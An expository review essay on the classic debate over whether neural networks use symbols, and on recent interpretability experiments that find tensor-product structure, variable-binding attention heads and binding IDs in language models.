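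*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) describes how a network can learn "went", lose it and then relearn it without a rule for adding *-ed*. At first, the vocabulary is small and mostly irregular, and the connections produce "went" reliably. Then many regular verbs arrive. The same connections have to produce their past tenses too, and the strong tendency to add *-ed* overrides "went". The network needs a lot more practice to build connections that cancel the ending for this verb. Every verb, regular or not, goes through the same process.

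Rumelhart hoped for a single account that would cover both rules and exceptions. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that everybody already believes one version of this idea, because the same neurons obviously produce both kinds of behaviour. The idea is controversial only if it means that the difference between following a rule and breaking it also disappears at the level of representations.

Both sides accept that networks represent things. Fodor and Pylyshyn reserve the word "eliminativist" for people who want to do without representation altogether. In the dispute about symbols, the word has a narrower meaning, so an eliminativist may still accept that a network's state is about a verb.

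Rumelhart and McClelland also questioned how much symbolic ability people have. Symbol systems can handle structures nested to any depth, but hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that the ability to handle such nesting is not essential to human thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered with a sentence that begins "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which is nested just as deeply and is easy to follow. They also noted that people often do better on hard sentences with more time or with pencil and paper, which suggests that the difficulty lies in memory and attention. This seems a good reply, but it shows only that people can handle some nesting, not that they do so with a general rule that would work at any depth.

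The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1990 that distributed representation is inherently non-symbolic because it stores items differently from a symbol system. A symbol system has a separate token for each item and combines tokens to form complex expressions, so one can point to where "Mary" occurs in a written sentence. In a fully distributed code, the same units store all the items at once, and no part of the state belongs to any one item.

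Van Gelder still thought such a code could have a kind of compositional structure, as long as one reliable process produces the code for the whole from the codes for its parts and another gets the parts back. The code that stores *a* + *b* in one unit and *a* − *b* in the other works this way for two numbers.

Van Gelder and Fodor both thought that a complex symbol must contain its parts. Van Gelder thought that distributed representation rules symbols out, while Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that the question of whether a representation has parts arises in the same way for distributed and local codes. Some philosophers have since replied to both that placing tokens side by side is just one way to implement a symbol system. If they are right, a network in which a representation's parts can be recovered and used might satisfy Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirements.

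### Symbolic laws as approximations

Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, rejected the choice between eliminating symbols and implementing them. He began by distinguishing two ways of doing a task. A beginner in physics may work through a problem by consciously applying written rules one after another. An expert often sees the answer without consciously applying rules, and fluent speakers also produce grammatical sentences this way. Researchers had generally assumed that experts and speakers follow similar rules unconsciously.

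Smolensky proposed a different account of these intuitive abilities, in which a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity distributed across many units. Complete and exact laws exist only for the units, in the form of numerical equations. The patterns affect one another in such complicated ways that a researcher can usually predict their behavior only roughly. Any description in terms of concepts and rules will therefore be incomplete, informal, or slightly wrong.

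He explains the middle position, limitivism, by comparing the two levels to classical and quantum mechanics. Newton's laws predict the path of a thrown ball extremely well, although the exact laws are those of quantum mechanics. Symbolic rules would likewise describe the large-scale structure of thought, while the equations for the units would also cover the details. A theory of networks should then establish where the symbolic approximation works and explain why.

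Both the implementation view and Smolensky's place a symbolic description above a numerical one, but they differ on whether the symbolic description is enough to predict what the system does. When a computer translates a program into machine code, a reader can predict the output from the program alone, and the machine code matters only if something breaks. If Smolensky is right about intuitive abilities, a symbolic description of them is never sufficient in this way. Some of what the network does, even when it is working normally, can be predicted only from the numerical description.

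Smolensky allowed that conscious rule-following could be nearly exact. A network that understood language could store an instruction as a pattern, retrieve it when it applied, and carry it out before retrieving the next. A description in rules would then fit the network closely. He therefore expected symbolic descriptions to fit better for some tasks than for others, even within one network.

Smolensky offered all this as a hypothesis and thought a serious empirical assessment was at least a decade away. Fodor and Pylyshyn had an objection that did not depend on that assessment. Smolensky emphasised that units represent finer features than words do, but traditional theories also break concepts down into features, so this difference does not settle the dispute. A network whose units stand for very fine features may still have no way to represent who loves whom.

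### A sentence as a matrix

In 1990, Smolensky described a way to build vectors that represent who loves whom. He called these vectors tensor product representations. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), which Smolensky co-wrote, introduces them by describing the problem they solve.

Suppose a network encodes a sentence by adding up vectors for its words. We can leave out the verb, and let *cats* be (1, 0) and *dogs* be (0, 1). Then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both become (1, 1), because the order of addition makes no difference. Adding vectors for the grammatical positions doesn't help. If *subject* is (1, 1) and *object* is (1, −1), the total for both sentences is (3, 1). The sum includes both nouns and both positions but doesn't show which noun goes with which position.

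A tensor product representation treats each noun as a filler and each position as a role, and multiplies them before it adds anything. To multiply a filler by a role, we multiply every entry of the one by every entry of the other. The filler (*a*, *b*) and the role (*c*, *d*) give a matrix with the rows (*ac*, *ad*) and (*bc*, *bd*). The code for the whole structure is the sum of these matrices,

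*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …,

where each *f* is a filler, each *r* is its role, and ⊗ is the tensor product.

| Step | cats chase dogs | dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition of the nouns | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Subject noun ⊗ subject | rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) | rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) |
| Object noun ⊗ object | rows (0, 0) and (1, −1) | rows (1, −1) and (0, 0) |
| Sum of the two matrices | rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) | rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) |

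The sums differ, so the code distinguishes the two sentences. We can also recover the subject from a matrix, which is called unbinding. We multiply each row of the matrix by the subject vector, entry by entry, and add up the results. For "cats chase dogs", the first row gives 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, and the second gives 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0. Multiplying the subject vector by itself in the same way gives 2, so we divide both numbers by 2 to get (1, 0), or *cats*. For "dogs chase cats", the same steps give (0, 1), or *dogs*.

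Unbinding works here because the subject and object vectors are perpendicular (1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0), so the noun in the object role contributes nothing when we retrieve the subject. Perpendicular roles are convenient but not necessary. McCoy and colleagues explain that unbinding can be exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

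Three roles can't be independent if each role vector has only two entries. Suppose we put the verb back and give it the role (1, 0), which is half the sum of *subject* and *object*. If we ask for the subject of "cats chase dogs" as before, we get *cats* plus half the vector for *chase*. A later layer might still recognise this as *cats*, since *cats* may still be the closest noun. In such a network, the statement "the subject is *cats*" would be a good approximation, and its small errors would depend on the numbers in the vectors. This is one simple way limitivism could be true.

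A network could instead have a separate vector for every pairing, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object", and add those. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already considered and rejected this. With 10,000 nouns and 10 roles, the network would need 100,000 unrelated vectors, and learning to represent cats as the subject wouldn't help it represent them as the object. Simple pairings also can't fully represent "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", because "John as subject" and "Mary as object" don't specify whether John loves Mary or hates her. Tensor products need only 10,000 filler vectors and 10 role vectors, and every pairing involving cats uses the same filler. The longer sentence needs more specific roles, such as "subject of the first clause", but no new fillers.

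A real network is unlikely to store a tidy matrix. McCoy and colleagues therefore allow a linear transformation that stretches, rotates and shifts the matrix into a vector of any length, *W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + *b*, where *W* is a table of weights and *b* is a fixed vector. The resulting numbers may look meaningless, but the vectors for different sentences keep their relations to one another. The researchers use this form to test whether trained models contain such structure.

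### Whether the constituents are really there

In 1990, Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued that tensor products don't answer the systematicity argument, because a tensor product's constituents don't actually occur when the whole does.

The difficulty doesn't show up with the numbers we chose, because each noun has its own row. Suppose instead that *cats* is (1, 1) and *dogs* is (1, −1), with the roles unchanged. Then *cats* as subject has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), and *dogs* as object has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their sum has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2). Two of the four units are at zero, although *cats* as subject alone would put all four at 1. Unbinding still returns *cats* exactly, even though the pattern for *cats* as subject appears nowhere in the state.

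When someone writes "cats chase dogs", the word "cats" is on the page and can affect a reader. The network in our example is in the state for the whole sentence but not in the state for *cats* as subject, and Fodor and McLaughlin argued that a state the network isn't in can't cause anything. We can split the vector into parts, but in infinitely many ways. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) is also the sum of one with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) and one with rows (0, 0) and (0, 2), neither of which encodes a noun in one of our roles.

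Smolensky agreed that the constituents don't drive the processing as symbols on a tape do, since the activity of the units drives it. But he argued that the constituents are real parts of the state, in the same sense that component forces in physics are real parts of the force they add up to. He held that they belong in the explanation because they explain why the numerical processing has the effects it has.

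Our example shows what he had in mind. Reversing the sign of the second column turns the matrix for "cats chase dogs" into the one for "dogs chase cats". This works with either set of noun vectors, and would work for any other pair of nouns, because it swaps the subject and object vectors. The network changes two numbers and never extracts the nouns to handle them separately. But the only short explanation of why the same change works for every sentence is that it swaps the roles, so the network is following a rule that is sensitive to form.

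Whether this satisfies Fodor and Pylyshyn's third requirement depends on what "causally active" means. Tensor products fail if a constituent must be a separate physical item that acts on other items, but they can pass if it is enough that changing the constituent alone produces the matching change in behaviour. For example, we can add (*dogs* − *cats*) ⊗ *subject* to the state for "cats chase dogs", and unbinding then gives *dogs* as both subject and object. Interchange interventions rely on this second standard. It also helps answer the objection that a vector has endlessly many decompositions, because later layers respond to some of them and not to others, although the results on rival mappings showed that more than one can remain.

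Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that a theory must explain why systematicity is guaranteed, not just show that a network can be systematic. Queloz describes this as a demand for necessity. Someone could build a network that encodes "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". This is a fair criticism of tensor products as a complete theory of thought. However, a symbol system could also contain a rule that bars "Mary" from being the subject of "loves". Constituents make systematicity easy to explain, but they guarantee it only if the rules apply to all nouns alike.

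### Symbols as a description of the task

Language models have made it hard to keep assuming, as both sides could for many years, that ordinary networks are not very systematic. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on whether networks can combine familiar parts in new ways. In one study, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training data, and such models generally follow the rules of syntax when they produce new text.

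Griffiths and colleagues argue that a new architecture and perfectly systematic training data are not enough to produce this ability. Practice at generalising seems to help. In meta-learning, a network trains on many small tasks, each with a few examples to learn from and new cases to solve. It gradually learns to use the examples to solve the new cases, and can then do the same in a task it hasn't seen. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni used this method to train a network that combined newly learned items much as people do and made some of the same mistakes. Queloz thinks Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge has been met, or nearly met.

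Griffiths and colleagues conclude that systematic behaviour no longer counts as evidence for symbols inside a system, whether a network or a person. They suggest that symbols belong mainly at Marr's computational level. Text, computer code and mathematics come from systems with symbols and rules, so a network trained on them has to approximate those systems, which helps explain its behaviour. A network whose answers agree with logic may be applying rules of inference, or closely approximating their results by other means.

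This proposal describes the problem a system solves, not the machinery that solves it, so it is compatible with all three positions. Addition, for example, is a symbolic task whether a device adds digit by digit or looks up the answer in a table. Griffiths and colleagues agree that a network might implement a traditional symbol system, or might work so differently that talk of symbols should be dropped, and they expect the truth to lie somewhere in between. Fodor could also use their evidence to argue that if language models are systematic, they must have acquired constituents during training. Behaviour alone can't decide between these readings, because each of them predicts systematic answers.

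### Symbolic and distributed processing side by side

In *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, Boleda (2025) argues that language models do some things in a nearly symbolic way and others in a distributed way. She thinks they do so because some parts of language follow strict rules and others don't. English requires "a student is", not "a student are", but "a group of students" can take either verb because the meaning of "group" interferes with the grammar. Similarly, nobody has found a rule that settles what counts as a game.

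Networks can produce both graded and nearly discrete responses because some of their functions are non-linear. The sigmoid, for example, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its output rises from 0.50 to 0.62 when its input rises from 0 to 0.5, but only from 0.998 to 0.999 when its input rises from 6 to 7. A unit can therefore respond gradually to some inputs and almost like a switch to others, and training determines how the network uses it.

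Boleda calls processing near-symbolic when a small part of the network is causally involved in a single linguistic construct. Her favourite case is an older translation network in which changing the value of one unit altered the Spanish for "the interested parties" from *las partes interesadas* to *los partidos interesados*, so that the article, noun and adjective all changed from feminine to masculine. She also cites an attention head in BERT that links a possessive such as "its" to the noun it belongs with, even when several words come between them. But one study found that about 90% of the attention heads in GPT-2 Small respond to several unrelated properties. Boleda emphasises the other 10%, because the network could have worked without any specialised heads.

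She admits that her definition is fuzzy, and she doesn't expect language models ever to be complete symbol systems. A reviewer of her paper objected that nobody had shown that these local mechanisms work as symbolic components in a larger sense. The objection seems right, since a unit that switches gender on and off, like the labelled node in Fodor and Pylyshyn's network, has a clear content and effect but need not be part of any larger representation.

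People use "symbolic" to mean several things, which is part of the difficulty. Boleda groups it with "discrete" and "local", while Fodor and Pylyshyn focus on whether representations have constituents. Eliasmith and Bechtel warn against using discrete versus continuous codes as the dividing line, because nearly all network models run on digital representations. Testing for local codes and testing for constituents can give opposite results. In the matrix with the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), no unit belongs to a noun or to a role, so a search for specialised units would find nothing symbolic, but unbinding recovers both nouns exactly.

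## Experiments that find symbolic structure in language models

If no single unit represents a noun or a role, researchers have to look for constituents in the activation as a whole. McCoy and colleagues do this with a method called DISCOVER. They fit the tensor product formula to a network's activations, replace the activations with the formula's output, and check whether the network still gives the right answers.

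### Fitting the formula to small networks

The running example is a small recurrent network that reverses lists of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. An encoder reads the letters and produces one vector of 64 numbers, and a decoder writes the reversed list from that vector alone. The vector must therefore encode the letters and their order, but nobody designed the encoding.

DISCOVER needs a hypothesis about the roles. It then learns a vector for each letter, a vector for each role, and the linear transformation that turns the resulting matrix into 64 numbers. Training brings the formula's output as close as possible to the encoder's vectors. For lists DISCOVER hasn't seen, the researchers give the formula's vector to the network's original decoder and count how often the whole output is correct.

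They compared five sets of roles, shown here for the list Q M Z C.

| Roles | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Right to left | 4th from the end | 3rd from the end | 2nd from the end | last |
| Bidirectional | 1st, and 4th from the end | 2nd, and 3rd from the end | 3rd, and 2nd from the end | 4th, and last |
| Neighbours | between the start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and the end |
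| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

They trained ten copies of the network. With bidirectional roles, the decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time for every copy. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well and left-to-right roles did poorly, as one might expect, since the network has to start from the end of the list. The bag of words, which ignores order, also did poorly.

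The formula is quite rigid, so it could not fit just any set of codes. With left-to-right roles, for example, the code for Q M Z, minus the code for Q S, plus the code for V S, must equal the code for V M Z, and this need not be true of a network. Extra roles didn't guarantee a better fit, since the 21 bidirectional roles fitted better than the 729 neighbour roles.

The researchers repeated the test with four kinds of network, including transformers and networks with neither recurrence nor attention, on three tasks that depend on letter order. Bidirectional roles averaged 0.973 in the worst of the twelve combinations of network and task, and above 0.99 in the others. When the task was to sort letters alphabetically, which makes their original order irrelevant, the bag of words also fitted reasonably well. The networks apparently encode order mainly when the task depends on it.

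### What a full stop stores

A language model has an activation for every token but no single vector for a sentence. Earlier work had found that punctuation marks accumulate information about the text before them, so McCoy and colleagues studied the activation at the full stop. They used seven open models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemma-3-27B.

For each model, the researchers trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding words from the full stop's activation. The decoder was always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It usually reproduced more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns exactly, and usually more than 50% of sentences with more varied grammar. The researchers then fitted the formula and gave its output to the same decoder. For simple sentences, the roles *subject*, *verb* and *object* gave perfect scores. Bidirectional roles worked well for lists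 and complex sentences.

Roles based on grammar did clearly worse on the complex sentences, even when the researchers trained new decoders to produce a diagram of the sentence's grammar instead of its words. So at the full stop, these models seem to store a sentence mostly as words in numbered positions. This structure is symbolic, but much simpler than the grammatical trees linguists use.

Like a probe, a newly trained decoder can't show that the language model uses the same information the decoder does. The researchers therefore ran a larger test in which GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, had to produce the answers itself.

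### Arithmetic, logic, code and language

GPT-OSS performed six tasks: arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting an English sentence (in the passive, in the present tense, or as a question). For each task, the researchers replaced the activations of the input tokens at all 25 layers with the formula's output, leaving only the fixed instructions and worked examples at the start of the prompt unchanged.

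The best-fitting roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter in the list called x". They were also defined on the assumption that each token's activation encodes that token and everything before it. In "The spy helped the poet", the activation at "helped" would contain "The", "spy" and "helped", each in a role that combines the word's position with the position of the token that stores it. For example, "spy" would have the role "subject noun, stored at the verb".

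With these roles, GPT-OSS answered almost as accurately as it did with its own activations. The largest gap in accuracy was 2.36%, in arithmetic. Roles that put only one word in each activation did worse, which suggests that the activations combine several constituents.

Task-specific roles outnumbered the next-best type of role in five of the six tasks, so part of their advantage could come from having more vectors to adjust. But they also performed best on syllogisms, where there were fewer of them (1,772, compared with 1,956 bidirectional roles).

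### Editing one constituent

An experimenter can change the third letter of Q M Z to U by subtracting the vector for "Z in third place" from the network's own activation and adding the vector for "U in third place". This changes nearly every number in the activation but only one constituent of the sequence it represents.

DISCOVER learns only to reproduce activations, so these edits test the formula on something it wasn't trained for. Distributed alignment search, by contrast, learns its directions from interventions. McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, and on average 90.3% of the edits produced the expected answer.

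| Edit | Share with the expected answer |
|---|---|
| Change the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to 8, so that the answer goes from −14 to −34 | 0.978 |
| Change which function a program calls | 0.95 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from the object of a sentence to the subject | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 0.958 |

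The last kind of edit can also require a verb inside the clause to change from singular to plural, and GPT-OSS made that change in its output.

Editing only the word's own activation usually worked almost as well for replacing the word, but it worked much less well for moving it. Information about which word occurs seems to be mostly at that word's position, while information about its place in the structure seems to be spread over later tokens.

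An edit that appears to move an adjective from one noun to another might only be moving it from fifth to eighth place in the sentence. The researchers checked this with pairs of edits that move an adjective by the same number of places but between different grammatical positions. One edit moved "popular" from "tutor" to "librarian" in "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian". The other made the same change in "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". If only word order mattered, each edit would work on both sentences.

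Edits applied to the right sentence succeeded at least 94% of the time. Edits applied to the wrong sentence worked at most 7% of the time with prepositional phrases, as in these examples, but in some cases worked more than half the time with relative clauses. GPT-OSS's code therefore reflects grammar here, but some of it apparently still depends on word order.

### Pairings the formula has not seen

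A good fit doesn't prove that the network binds fillers to roles, because the formula could also fit a network that has an unrelated vector for every pairing. Suppose the formula represents *cats* as (1, 0), *dogs* as (0, 1), *subject* as (1, 0) and *object* as (0, 1). Each of the four pairings then has its own entry in the matrix, and the linear transformation can turn each entry into any vector, so the formula works as a lookup table.

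To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues left certain pairings out of the formula's training data. For instance, C might never appear in third place in the formula's training data, although it did in the network's. If the network's codes for different pairings were unrelated, the formula could not predict the codes for the missing ones.

Guessing could still give a correct answer when the formula can't place every letter. Suppose a list of six letters contains three unseen pairings. The formula can place the other three letters, which leaves three letters for three places. They can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so a guess is right one time in six. With *n* unseen pairings, the chance is 1/*n*!, and a network that binds systematically should score higher.

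The formula clearly beat this baseline for nearly all the small networks, for all seven language models at the full stop (except sometimes in the first layer), and for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic, one of the six. In a preliminary test with two unseen pairings, the score for arithmetic was 0.43, compared with 0.5 for guessing. GPT-OSS may therefore encode numbers in these problems in a way that doesn't separate cleanly into a digit and a place.

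The researchers checked their reasoning on two networks whose codes they had built themselves, one using tensor products and the other using a random vector for each pairing. DISCOVER fitted both well on pairings it had seen, but it generalised to unseen pairings only for the tensor product network. The high scores in the earlier tests would therefore be possible without systematic binding, which is why testing on unseen pairings matters.

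For some networks, the formula generalised only with a penalty for using more dimensions than it needs. At the full stops of three language models, its score on examples with five unseen pairings was 0.00 without the penalty and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it. The penalty keeps the formula from becoming a lookup table, but as the random code shows, it can't create a regularity that the network lacks.

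### Exact symbols or approximate ones

McCoy and colleagues conclude that their results favour limitivism. They argue that eliminativism fits poorly because the symbolic description predicts so much, and that implementationalism fits poorly because the description doesn't predict everything.

Their most striking evidence comes from the complex sentences. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder reconstructed 71% of the sentences from the real activations at the full stop but 96% from the formula's output, even though it had been trained only on real activations. They infer that the activations have an imperfect symbolic structure, that the decoder learned to rely on this structure, and that it does better when the formula supplies a clean version.

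The first part of this is convincing, because the decoder could hardly have learned to read a code that was absent from its training data. But the result doesn't show that the code is imperfect. DISCOVER receives the correct words and their places, estimates what each contributes to the activation, and drops everything else. What it drops may include noise and information that GPT-OSS uses for other purposes, such as predicting how the next sentence begins. An exact symbolic code could therefore produce the same two scores if its vector also held other information.

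The average of 0.903 for edits is also ambiguous, because even an exact symbol system would score below 1 if the researchers had chosen slightly wrong roles or if the vectors they learned for each term were slightly off.

A better test would be whether the part of the activation that the formula omits affects what GPT-OSS does. On the six tasks, leaving it out lowered accuracy by at most 2.36%, so a symbolic description was nearly sufficient, which is close to what an implementationalist would predict. However, the researchers measured accuracy and didn't report whether GPT-OSS makes the same mistakes with the formula's output as with its own activations. GPT-OSS gets about a quarter of the syllogisms wrong, and if those errors depend on numerical details that the formula leaves out, limitivism would be right about them even though overall accuracy hardly changes.

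Limitivism also includes the claim that networks approach symbol systems in some limit, but McCoy and colleagues leave open which one. It might be more training, a larger network, higher numerical precision or less noise. Until someone specifies the limit, the view doesn't predict, for example, that larger models should fit the formula better. The experiments do support the claim that a description in terms of fillers and roles is accurate enough for researchers to predict and change most answers on these tasks. That counts strongly against the eliminativist claim that such descriptions are only loose summaries, but it doesn't settle whether the remaining errors come from the network or from the description.

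### What DISCOVER leaves open

The experimenters supply the roles, and they chose tasks where they could make good guesses. A successful fit doesn't show that the network uses exactly those roles. Bidirectional roles contain all the information in left-to-right roles, so they would also fit a network that only counts from the left. McCoy and colleagues accept this because they wanted to know whether networks use some tensor product code, not which one. Several other schemes for binding vectors are special cases of their formula, and the method doesn't distinguish between them either.

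These experiments used a fixed list of roles, so they didn't test whether one structure can be placed inside another to any depth, a question that mattered a great deal to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

The networks have also not shown the ability that constituents were supposed to explain. In a 2020 study that McCoy and colleagues describe, Kim and Linzen trained networks to turn English sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was the object. This seems odd if networks bind words to roles systematically. But DISCOVER withholds word-role pairings from the formula, not from the network, so it tests whether the codes for familiar pairings follow a pattern. It doesn't test whether the network can produce the right code for a new pairing.

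They illustrate the difference with word2vec, an older program that learns one vector per word. Its vectors for *king*, *man*, *woman* and *queen* roughly satisfy *king* − *man* + *woman* = *queen*. If *queen* had never appeared in the training text, word2vec would have no vector for it, or only an arbitrary one. The pattern comes from training on each word. Networks could likewise have compositional codes only for combinations that appeared in their training data.

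DISCOVER also doesn't explain how a network builds these codes or computes with them. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, by Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), describes how a transformer could in principle run symbolic programs. Researchers have to examine the components of trained models to find out what those models actually do.

### Attention heads that handle variables

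Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task that depends only on form. The prompt contains two examples of a pattern made from random tokens, followed by an incomplete third. In the pattern ABA the last token repeats the first, as in "cup tin cup", and in ABB it repeats the second, as in "cup tin tin". After two ABA examples and "pen hat", the answer is "pen". The tokens change every time, so learned associations between them don't help. Llama-3.1 70B answered correctly 95% of the time.

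The researchers propose that it solves the task with three kinds of attention head.

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the last token of each example with the two before it. They pass on the position of the match, not the token itself. This position serves as the variable, A or B.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, look at the variables that ended the earlier examples and predict the one that should come next.
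- Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the token that has this variable in the incomplete example, and copy it.

To find the heads, they copied activations between prompts. Suppose one prompt contains ABA examples and ends with "pen hat", and another contains ABB examples and ends with "hat pen". The answer to both is "pen". If a head's output in the second prompt stands for the word "pen", copying it into the first prompt should leave the answer unchanged. If it stands for "repeat the second token", the answer should become "hat", which is the answer to neither prompt. Copying from a small number of heads in the early and middle layers pushed the model towards "hat". In a separate test for tokens rather than variables, the effect appeared in later layers, as the hypothesis predicts.

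The heads also attended to the expected positions. When the researchers disabled the most important heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. Disabling the least important heads in the same layers had no such effect until nearly all of them were disabled. Yang and colleagues conclude that the heads are necessary and sufficient for the task. "Sufficient" is too strong if it means that these heads could do the task alone, because the rest of the model was running in every test.

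They found good evidence for the same mechanism in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, and on letter-string and verbal analogies as well as the original task. The evidence for GPT-2 was less clear. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, Wessel traced the three stages in three model families and detected them well before the models became accurate. She could also copy middle-stage activations between prompts with no tokens in common, as one would expect if that stage works on variables.

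Of these experiments, this one comes closest to finding a rule that operates on symbols by their form. The same heads apply "repeat the first token" to whatever tokens occur, whereas the labelled nodes that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised need a new connection for each case. But the variables are not fully abstract, because the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads were similar mainly when the variable was the same, but also somewhat similar when the token was the same. Yang and colleagues therefore think that the model carries out their three steps only approximately. They suggest that this information about tokens might explain why models, like people, often reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is identical.

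### How a variable stays attached to its value

Retrieval heads can find "pen" only if something marks it as belonging to variable A. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found such marks in a different task. A model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then has to name the city where Bob lives. According to Feng and Steinhardt, the model adds one vector, which they call a binding ID, to the activations for "Alice" and "France", and a different one to those for "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer, the model selects the country whose binding ID matches Bob's.

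They estimated the difference between the two binding IDs by averaging over many prompts, and used it to swap the IDs of the two countries in LLaMA-30B. The model's accuracy, measured against the original text, fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the second, because it gave each person the other's city. Swapping the IDs of the people had much the same effect. Swapping both brought accuracy back to 0.97 and 0.99, since the IDs matched again. Using random vectors instead of the estimated difference had almost no effect on accuracy.

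Simple addition fails when everything goes into one vector, but it works here because each token has its own activation. The activation for "Alice" contains her ID, and the activation for "France" contains the same ID. Binding IDs can therefore link items at different positions, whereas a tensor product can hold several linked items in one activation, as GPT-OSS appears to do.

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model from two families, but also found a question-answering task for which the model used another method. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) identified a subspace that mainly encodes the order in which people and their attributes appear, and showed that changing the activations in it changes which attributes the model links to which people. The ID may therefore be little more than "first" or "second".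 Such a code might work poorly for long lists, as the results for Gemma-2-2B suggested.

### What makes these mechanisms emerge

Symbol abstraction heads develop in language models during training, without anyone designing them. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns to find out what produces these heads. Each prompt had one complete example and one incomplete one. Their standard network had the same design as GPT-2 Small.

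The network developed symbol abstraction heads in an early layer, but not the other two kinds of head. It stored the two tokens of the incomplete example in separate subspaces and, depending on the rule, rotated the right one into the place from which it reads its answer. Two networks can therefore fit the same symbolic description of a task and still carry out part of the task quite differently.

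Li and Webb measure symbolic processing with what they call the flip rate. They average the activations at the last token of the complete example over many ABA prompts to get a vector *e*_A, and do the same over ABB prompts to get *e*_B. On a new ABA prompt they change the activation *z* at that position to

*z* − *e*_A + *e*_B

at every layer, and they make the opposite change on ABB prompts. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gives the answer that the other rule would give. If the network represents the rule in the same way whatever the tokens are, the rate should be near 100%.

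More varied training data raised it:

- With 200 different training prompts the flip rate was near 0%, and with 100,000 it was 100%.
- With a vocabulary of 100 tokens it was 5%, and from 500 tokens upwards it was close to 100%.
- With 100 tokens but ten rules instead of two, it was 95%.

The networks with very few training prompts also failed on new prompts, so their low flip rate is unsurprising. The 100-token networks are more informative because they answered new prompts correctly even though the edit barely affected them, so they had found some other solution. With much longer training, their flip rate rose sharply, although their accuracy had already levelled off. A much smaller network, with two layers instead of twelve, had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it became accurate, perhaps because it had too little capacity for the other solution.

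In another experiment, Li and Webb tied tokens to roles. At the extreme, half the vocabulary appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B, so the network could identify the rule from the last token of an example without comparing it with any other token. As the share of tied tokens rose from none to all, the flip rate fell from 98% to near 0, while accuracy on prompts like those in training stayed close to perfect. When the researchers swapped the roles of the two halves, networks with a small vocabulary failed, but those with a large vocabulary still performed well even when every token had been tied to a role, probably because comparing tokens was easier than learning each one's role.

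These flip rates come from prompts with exchanged roles, on which a network that uses the shortcut tends to be wrong even without an edit. The low flip rate and the wrong answers therefore partly overlap as evidence. Together they still show that a network can be highly accurate on familiar data without having a general rule.

Li and Webb expected the transformer's design to matter too, so they removed the features that seemed most useful for handling symbols. The flip rate stayed at 100% for two modified designs and was about 90% for a third. A plain network with no attention also reached 100% in all five runs, although it took about twice as long to train. Tying tokens to roles lowered its flip rate, as it did for transformers. In a second task, which required linking people to attributes as in Feng and Steinhardt's experiment, both kinds of network again reached 100%.

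Li and Webb conclude that varied data, rather than architecture, is the main cause of symbolic processing. The evidence is good for their tasks. But a network can reach a flip rate of 100% just by representing which of two rules applies, independently of the tokens. Such a variable needn't combine with anything, so it falls short of what Fodor and Pylyshyn required. It is also unclear how the network without attention applies the rule after identifying it, and nobody has tried to fit that network with fillers and roles.

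Architecture does seem to matter for at least one related ability. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks on transcripts of adults talking with children. Each word had one token in speech and a different token in descriptions of the scene. Transformers and state-space models, another recent design, learned to use the scene to predict the spoken word. LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network that compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size state, did not.

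## Computations that are hard to state in symbols

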